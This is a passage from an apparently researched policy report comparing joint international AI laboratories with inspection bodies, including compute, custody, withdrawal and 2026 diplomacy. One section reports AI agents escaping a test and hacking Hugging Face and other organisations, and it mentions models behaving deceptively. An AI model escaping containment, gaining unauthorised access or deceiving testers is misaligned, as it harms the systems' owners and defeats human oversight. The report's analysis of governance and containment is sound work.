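| Compared with the estimate for GPT-4 | Nearly 2 times | About 140 times |

EFAI's training run would use enough computation to train a model with 400 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by 6. With 15 trillion fragments, that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) describes a European competition to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The competition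 will fund a single project, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

EFAI could therefore train a model about as large as the leading ones of 2024, if enough of its chips were in one place. It could also run many smaller experiments with new methods. But even if it used all five years of its computing time on one run, it would reach only about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the 10²⁷ threshold at which MacAskill's treaty would require a developer to ask permission. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would pass that threshold in about a month.

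Since the Centre made its request, American companies have started building computing clusters that draw about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. At about two kilowatts per chip with cooling, the 400,000 GPUs in the Centre's proposed laboratory would need 0.8 gigawatts, slightly less than one of these clusters.

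The spending gap is wider still. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a group of 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists complained that American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, while the EU had committed tens of billions of euros. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) added up the four companies' plans, which come to about 2 billion dollars a day, although some of that pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. EFAI's first phase is valued at just over 1 billion euros, which is less than the four companies' spending for one day.

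According to Clubic, the EU hopes to raise another 30 billion euros for its seven AI gigafactories, and EuroHPC, which will oversee them, has a budget of 8.2 billion euros. The total size of these data centres shows how much computing Europe could sell, but not how large a model one laboratory could train, because they will have many separate customers.

A joint laboratory's value would depend on more than its budget. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and suggests testing each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy method that examines existing rivals, new entrants, suppliers, customers and substitutes. By this test, a joint laboratory that trained ordinary language models would be in a poor position, because it would buy its chips from one or two powerful suppliers and offer its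 members something they could already get from several companies. A laboratory that studied neglected methods would at least have fewer rivals.

MacAskill's project would have to outspend the companies. Its members would invest in proportion to their shares, so a trillion-dollar training run would cost the United States $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion together. If those eight split their part equally, each would owe almost $19 billion, about 7 per cent of New Zealand's annual output. The draft treaty eases the burden by letting members pay in goods and services. The Netherlands, for example, could contribute chipmaking machines. The project would also sell its remaining shares in stages to finance successive runs.

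### Whether a treaty body would be too slow

| Body | Proposed | Founding agreement signed | In operation | Years from proposal to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1953 | 1957 (smaller accelerator) | About 8 |
| Intelsat | 1961 | 1964 | 1965 (first satellite) | 4 |
| Space station | 1984 | 1988, replaced in 1998 | 2000 (first resident crew) | Almost 17 |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 | 2034 (planned) | About 49 |

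Even Intelsat's four years would be a long time in AI. The Centre for Future Generations has estimated that the cost of a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, the cost would rise about 150-fold in four years (3.5⁴), and a budget that matched the leading companies' when governments proposed a laboratory would be far too small when it opened. Costs cannot grow that fast for very long, but a fixed budget would be inadequate even if they grew much more slowly.

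The European Union has a further timing problem because it sets its main budget for seven years at a time. The 59 entrepreneurs and scientists warned that any AI funding left out of the 2028–2034 budget would not be available before 2035, IO+ reported.

Chatham House (2026) doubts that governments will make much progress on AI before a crisis forces them to act. It recommends preparing existing institutions to respond, since a treaty would first need diplomatic agreement. For example, it suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's procedures for coordinating governments in a financial crisis to cover shocks caused by AI. This is a good argument against waiting for a new treaty before preparing for emergencies. It is less relevant to joint development, because the Financial Stability Board cannot train a model.

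An operating body can sometimes grow without a new treaty. Canada recently became the 39th state to take part in EuroHPC, so Canadian researchers can now apply for time on Jupiter. Canada is still choosing an operator for its own public AI supercomputer.

The main reply to the charge that a joint project would be slow is that it could absorb companies that already have the chips, staff and models. MacAskill's project would hire one or more of them, much as Intelsat made Comsat its manager. Comsat had already ordered the first satellite when the other members signed, so it reached orbit only eight months later. ITER, by contrast, had to create a staff and seven domestic agencies for a machine that no one had built.

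This reply is convincing about how soon research could begin, but not about how soon the project could be made safe for its members. A company's existing data centres would not have shutdown switches for nine governments, or the security to resist a hostile state. MacAskill also wants half of the computers outside the United States, and those data centres would need land, power and permits in several countries. If the project started training before they were ready, the allies would depend on American goodwill when they most needed protection. Waiting for them would lose much of the speed gained by hiring a company.

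### One secure site or many keepers

Custody means control of the model weights and the computers that run them. The MAGIC proposal would keep both in one of the world's most secure facilities, while MacAskill would divide them among the founders.

| Threat | One site | Weights and computers divided among states |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | One perimeter to guard | Stored weights are safer, but each data centre that runs the model is a target |
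| Seizure by a host government | The host gets everything | The host gets its own computers and any model running on them |
| Accident or attack at one place | Work may stop completely | Other sites can continue |
| Obstruction by one member | Mainly a danger from the host | Anyone with a shutdown switch can stop the work |

Under Forethought's plan, a thief would need six of the nine key parts held by the founders to unlock the stored weights. In a hypothetical case where the thief has an independent one in ten chance of stealing each part, they would get six or more in about one of every 16,000 attempts. Against a single site with the same weakness, one attempt in ten would succeed.

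However, the divided key does not protect a working copy. Some AI chips can keep data encrypted during use, but this does not reliably stop a government that holds the chips and has laboratory tools to attack them. Each founder would also have to guard the data centres in its own territory, and a thief could get in where security was weakest, as Khan did at Urenco.

Dividing the key would change who had power in the project. Four founders could keep the stored weights locked regardless of the vote. Six allies could unlock them without the United States, although they could never pass a decision without it. The shutdown switches would go further by letting a founder with less than 2 per cent of the votes stop a project in which the United States had 52 per cent. Allies would value that power, but it might lead the United States to refuse the switches.

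The founders could match custody more closely to votes by requiring several of them to act together to shut down the data centres. If three were required, one nervous or careless government could not stop the work alone, but three allies would have to agree quickly in an emergency, perhaps under American pressure.

### A laboratory modelled on high-containment biology

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a design for a joint AI laboratory in *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025). The design bases the laboratory's governance on the operating procedures and decision-making of virus laboratories at Biosafety Level 4, the highest of the four levels of containment. An earlier CIGI discussion paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, included a joint international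 laboratory for some AI development, but as one part of a wider system of international institutions.

The four levels match precautions to the danger of the organism. According to *Biosafety Level Requirements*, from ASPR, an office of the US health department, researchers at level 1 handle microbes not known to make healthy adults ill and can work on an open bench without special equipment. At level 4, they study viruses such as Ebola, using sealed cabinets or wearing airtight suits with their own air supply. Filters clean the air that leaves the building. In the United States, a committee reviews experiments before they begin, and federal officials inspect the laboratory and vet the staff who handle the most dangerous organisms.

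A similar system for AI would let universities work freely on small models and reserve the most dangerous research for a sealed facility. A committee independent of the research team would approve each large training run. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also discuss how the laboratory could keep its research from leaking and what it should do if it finds signs of a global security threat.

Biologists can usually choose a containment level because they know what kind of organism they have, but the AI committee would have to choose before training, when nobody knew what the model could do. An AI laboratory would also have to release its model, or at least the model's answers, before members could benefit, whereas a virus laboratory can publish its findings without ever releasing the virus.

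Biological laboratories do not provide a finished model of international government either, because rules for working inside them have spread much further than any outside authority to inspect them. Global BioLabs (2023), a project that tracks these laboratories, found that governments' public health institutions run more than 60 per cent of those at biosafety level 4, and that about three-quarters are in cities, where an escape could do the most harm. It was also concerned about a boom in construction, particularly where oversight was weak.

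Smallpox is the best exception. The only two laboratories known to keep the virus are in the United States and Russia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both, and an international committee advises it on the research the laboratories propose. The two rivals accept outside scrutiny, but each keeps its own stock, so this arrangement is closer to dividing custody between states than to a joint laboratory.

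Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare their proposed laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". A national programme can rely on a single chain of command and existing secrecy laws. A joint laboratory involves more people who might leak its secrets, but it lets other governments see the work, so they have less reason to fear the worst about it and start their own programmes.

The original Manhattan Project was more international than its reputation suggests. Britain contributed scientists, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 Roosevelt promised Churchill that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. It gave up the right in January 1948, when the United States still held every atomic bomb. A right of consent is therefore weak protection for a partner that has no share in custody.

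### Publishing, selling and sharing the results

A joint laboratory can publish its results, sell them or give them to its members, but publishing a model destroys most of its commercial value. EFAI promises open science, and the proposed "Airbus for AI" would use open infrastructure, according to Public AI. Reddel and Pataki want a laboratory that pays its shareholders dividends from model sales. They also expect it to serve society better than companies do because it would not exist to create value for shareholders. Both may be possible if the laboratory publishes its safety research and sells its applications. But members would disagree about what to publish and what to sell, especially if their taxpayers had been promised a return.

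MacAskill's project would own everything it made, and could transfer the rights to a company by a two-thirds vote. His draft treaty might rule out publishing capable models altogether, because it defines a secure model as one that others could not realistically turn into an unsafe one. Anyone who has a model's published weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The draft gives members the right to buy advanced AI chips, which could matter more to them than profits. It does not extend this right to non-members, even those "in good standing" that have agreed not to train frontier models. A hospital or university in such a country could pay for remote access to the project's models but might be unable to buy chips for its own computing centre. This would give countries a strong reason to join the project, or to resent it if they remained outside.

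Sastry and colleagues report a moral argument for sharing more widely, which is that everyone should receive some of the benefit from AI because everyone bears some of the risk, including people whose governments have no part in building it. This supports giving non-members a payment or service, but it does not show that the service should be AI. A country without reliable electricity might prefer the money. Ho and colleagues question whether access to AI would help poor communities more than other development aid.

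### Leaving and closing down

MacAskill's draft treaty has no article on withdrawal or dissolution. Under the general law of treaties, a member could then leave only if the founders had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to it, and lawyers could dispute this for more than a year. The member would also normally have to give a year's notice.

The 1998 space station agreement has a more useful withdrawal clause. Any partner may leave with a year's notice, but because the station depends on Canada's robotic arm, a departing Canada would have to ensure that the United States could keep using the arm and hand over any drawings, software and spare parts needed. An AI project could place the same duty on a member that supplied essential chips or machines.

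A departing founder would take more than equipment with it. The agreement would have to settle at least four matters:

- **The key.** The project would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy every copy that the old one could unlock.
- **The computers.** The remaining members would need to move the work out of the departing country's data centres, or buy them and trust it not to seize them.
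- **The staff.** Researchers would go home knowing how to build the model. A promise not to do similar work, which Hausenloy and colleagues wanted from MAGIC's scientists, would be hard to enforce against their own government.
- **The ban.** A state that left could otherwise start training frontier models the next day.

Urenco's treaty deals with a similar problem by keeping its rules on secrecy and peaceful use in force after a member withdraws. That works best against a small member, which could lose its supply of chips if it broke the rules. If the United States left, it would take half of the computers and probably the company that had built the model, and the other members might have little besides their parts of the key.

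MacAskill's arrangements would be temporary. The founders would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and a committee of experts could decide when AGI had arrived. Intelsat's smaller members expected the American lead to shrink before they renegotiated, but the United States' partners in MacAskill's project would renegotiate after it had had AGI for up to five years. They would do better to negotiate the permanent terms before the project achieved AGI.

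CERN's rule for dividing any surplus on dissolution would not work for model weights. States can share out money or buildings, but a state that receives a copy of the weights has the whole model. The members could give everyone a copy, leave one with a custodian or delete them all. Deletion would be the safest choice for a dangerous model, but no member could prove that it had not kept a copy. Members might also put off the decision for years, as the WHO's member states have done with smallpox. In 1996 they agreed in principle to destroy the last stocks of the virus in 1999, but two laboratories still have them.

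## Whether governments should build AI jointly or only inspect it, 2026

Few governments took up the designs for joint development in 2026. Governments put most of their effort into testing AI, reporting accidents and protecting chip supplies, and left companies to build it. Of the year's main initiatives, only EFAI, the European laboratory launched in December, would build AI itself.

| Date | Step | What it created | Role |
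|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Lunch at the G7 summit | Nothing binding | Talks |
| 16 July | World AI Cooperation Organization | A treaty organisation in Shanghai | Talks, and promises wider access to AI |
| 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian call | A proposal for an institution | Would inspect |
| September to November | US–China agreements | A dialogue and a planned channel for reporting incidents | Talks |
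| 9 November | Paris call | Voluntary commitments | Talks, and would coordinate testing |
| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Plans for five working groups | Protects supply chains |
| 2 December | EFAI | A planned laboratory | Would build |

### From Davos to the G7

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported scientific collaboration among developers as they get close to AGI. By the summer he was asking governments for something more modest. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, he and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international rules and standards for AI. This account comes from two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed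 an international forum for testing. The leaders at the summit made no binding commitments.

Hassabis published a more detailed plan in July. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wanted a standards body that the US government would back and AI companies would pay for. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

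Both plans describe national inspection bodies. Hassabis wanted his rules to cover every frontier model, wherever it came from, but did not explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. Other countries also had recent reason to worry about relying on Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls.

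### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and many African and Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

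WAICO's founders had a signed treaty within a year of China proposing the organization in July 2025, while CERN's treaty took almost four years. That counts against the claim that any treaty on AI must be too slow, but WAICO seems to require much less of its members. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its objectives, which include expanding cooperation, widening access to AI and promoting its safe and ethical use. A country can support all of these without admitting inspectors or giving up its own projects.

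### The Hugging Face break-in and the September call

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development.

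The presidents and prime ministers who met at the United Nations that month had these incidents in mind. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on 21 September. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

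The official list that day had 22 names, from 20 states and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is aspirational, since the signatories did not create an agency or choose the levels of AI ability that would trigger a meeting. The IAEA also has an easier task because its inspectors can weigh uranium, while governments have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

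Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misread the problem. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions.

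### The United States and China

A few days after the September call, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Trump ruled out closer cooperation, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," and put the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. With Intelsat, by contrast, the United States had gained influence by sharing its lead.

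Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing models before release and of keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

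Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent then said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither side could easily hold the other to it. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his remarks and adds that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, two days before the summit.

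### Paris and San Francisco

France did not join the September call, but on 9 November President Macron brought governments and companies together for a call of his own. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatories named by the Canadian prime minister's office: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

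The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for harm, and early warning of problems. Developers also agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. A public directory would list non-sensitive test results. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same article counts seven participating companies, which may mean those that took part in the meeting. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the discussion but did not appear among the signatories. He offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

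Six days later the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The text is reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply of chips and the minerals needed to make them. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies from outside control and to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains, AI adoption and AI security. The declaration does not provide for a joint laboratory or for inspections of one another's AI companies.

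This group is the closest that governments have come to the coalition in MacAskill's plan for an American-led AGI project. Five of the nine founding countries he proposes signed: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not. The signatories were cooperating on the supply of chips, which is much easier than agreeing on who gets a vote on how an AGI is run.

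### The case for red lines first

Some campaigners consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction from more urgent work. They want governments to begin with red lines, limits that no developer or government may cross. A red line might forbid releasing a system that can copy itself onto other computers without permission. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading AI companies, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Their letter, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warned that some systems had already behaved deceptively while developers were giving them more freedom to act. With weeks left before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

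The campaigners' argument has two premises, which are its first two steps:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years or even months, so governments should begin with whatever reduces the danger soonest.
2. The main obstacle to safety is weak enforcement and a lack of political will. More research would not remove it.
3. Merging all the leading companies into one laboratory and pausing their work would help, but the companies would resist and governments are unlikely to force them.
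4. Governments might really create a new laboratory that builds models, but it would lag well behind the leading companies and would not restrain them.
5. A joint centre for safety research would not restrain them either.
6. Therefore governments should first agree on red lines, then create an inspection body to enforce them.

EFAI is good evidence for the fourth step because its budget is tiny compared with those of the leading companies. The third step also fits the events of 2026, when the heads of three rival companies called for slower development within days of one another, but none offered to merge.

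The first premise also weakens the case for the campaigners' own remedy, because treaties with inspectors are slow too. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect in April 1997. If the danger is only months away, Spielkamp's proposal to prosecute companies under existing laws would do more than either a treaty or a laboratory. The premise favours red lines over a laboratory only if the danger is a few years off and governments can agree on simple limits quickly. To speed up agreement, the campaigners suggest settling the political principle first and the technical details later, as governments did for the ozone layer with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits two years afterwards. Governments took the opposite order with nuclear technology, creating the IAEA eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

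American policy in 2026 supports the second premise. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A lack of political will would block a treaty on red lines at least as firmly as a joint laboratory, and perhaps more firmly, since a laboratory offers its members something in return. Opinion in Washington varies, however. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of losing control of superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced development.

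The second premise is also too strong if it means research can wait. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, inspectors know enough to start. But a red line only marks where a developer must stop. Unless someone finds out how to build more capable systems safely, governments would have to keep the limit in place indefinitely, while better algorithms made it easier to break.

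### What inspectors would need

Defenders of joint laboratories reply that an inspection body needs its own computers and specialists to work. The consultants of 1946 said much the same of nuclear inspectors. AI inspectors need computers because testing a model thoroughly requires running it many times.

Checking how a company trained a model can take even more computing. Suppose the company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, dividing the training into 10,000 stretches. Inspectors pick 100 of them at random, start from the saved copy each time, repeat the training and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If the company falsified 3 per cent of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one is:

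1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95

Inspectors would have to repeat only 1 per cent of a training run, but for a run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, that is 10²⁵ operations. This would take about 26 days using all the public computing time planned for EFAI, even if all the chips were in one place. The inspectors would also need the company's training data and model weights, and they still could not detect a second run in an undeclared data centre.

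Another reason a testing centre would need strong security is that the models it tests could escape. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test before they broke into Hugging Face, so an international body that tested such systems could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. Its staff would have to know how to contain a model that tries to escape.

Governments could borrow much of this expertise from national institutes such as Britain's, and Japan also offered its own institute's experience at the Paris meeting. That would be quick and cheap, and would probably suit Norway or Canada. But China would have little reason to let British officials examine its models, and the United States would be no more willing to let Chinese officials examine its own. Rivals would more easily accept staff who answer to an international body, though the IAEA's long dispute with Iran shows that a government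 can distrust those too.

Governments can inspect frontier AI without building it together. Inspectors need a large cluster and some practice in training models, so that they can recognise how a company might hide a dangerous ability, but they can get that practice on models that are years behind the frontier. A serious inspection body would still be expensive, so governments cannot treat inspection as a cheap alternative to a joint laboratory.

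### Whether inspection would end the race

A better argument for joint development is that red lines on AI give no one a reason to slow down before reaching them. Companies would still compete to get there first, and each government would prepare to go further in case a rival did. Bessent's remarks in November illustrate the problem, since he described both an agreement with China and the need to stay ahead of it in the same interview. If the two countries shared a project, they would both own the result and have less to gain from beating each other to it.

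Arms control suggests that rivals can slow a race without owning anything together. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 by 1991, and each side inspected the other's bases to see that it was keeping its promise, which removed much of the reason to keep building. According to Fortune, some experts propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which each side would verify the other's restraint.

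AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because missiles are easy to count and have one purpose, whereas an observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also did not last, as the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden weapon. Even so, inspection would require less cooperation from rivals than a shared laboratory. A government that will not let foreign inspectors count its chips is unlikely to let foreign engineers help train its best model.

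A shared project can end a race only if the main competitors join it, and Trump has said he does not want to open American AI to China. Inspection faces the same reluctance, but the American and Chinese governments could approach it in small steps, and they have already agreed to compare their testing methods.

### What governments could combine

A jointly owned testing centre would be the easiest way to combine the two approaches. It would be an operating body with its own computers and staff, but it would run models that companies had built. The Paris signatories promised a common way of evaluating models, and the September signatories wanted every region to have access to trusted evaluation, but neither group said where the work would take place. Britain and Norway have made a start with the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026),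 published on 12 November, which covers cooperation on compute, AI security and international governance. Members could make part of their contributions to such a centre by providing computing time or lending specialists. The centre could begin by testing models that companies volunteer and move on to compulsory tests if governments later agreed on red lines.

Governments could also offer access to AI in exchange for inspection. Under a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspectors keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. WAICO promises wider access to AI, and the September call proposes verification. At least one country, Kazakhstan, signed both, so some governments evidently want the two together. A joint facility could give computing time or AI services to countries that let inspectors into their large data centres. This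 would mainly attract countries unlikely to build frontier AI anyway. The United States and China would each need another reason to take part, such as proof that the other was respecting the same limit.

Either kind of body could do some safety research. Rival governments would both benefit from better methods of shutting down a runaway model or detecting that it is deceiving its testers, and neither would lose much by sharing them. They would be more careful about sharing research that also makes models more capable or shows an attacker which safeguards to avoid.

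Governments would find it hardest to combine inspection with a laboratory that develops frontier models. Such a body would be inspecting its own competitors, and companies would have good reason to fear that their secrets would reach its engineers. The Atomic Development Authority would have avoided this conflict in the most dangerous work because it would have had no competitors there, but nobody outside the Authority would have inspected it. Governments that wanted both a frontier laboratory and an inspectorate would do better to create two organisations, with separate staff and no shared access to companies' models, and let the inspectors examine the laboratory as well.
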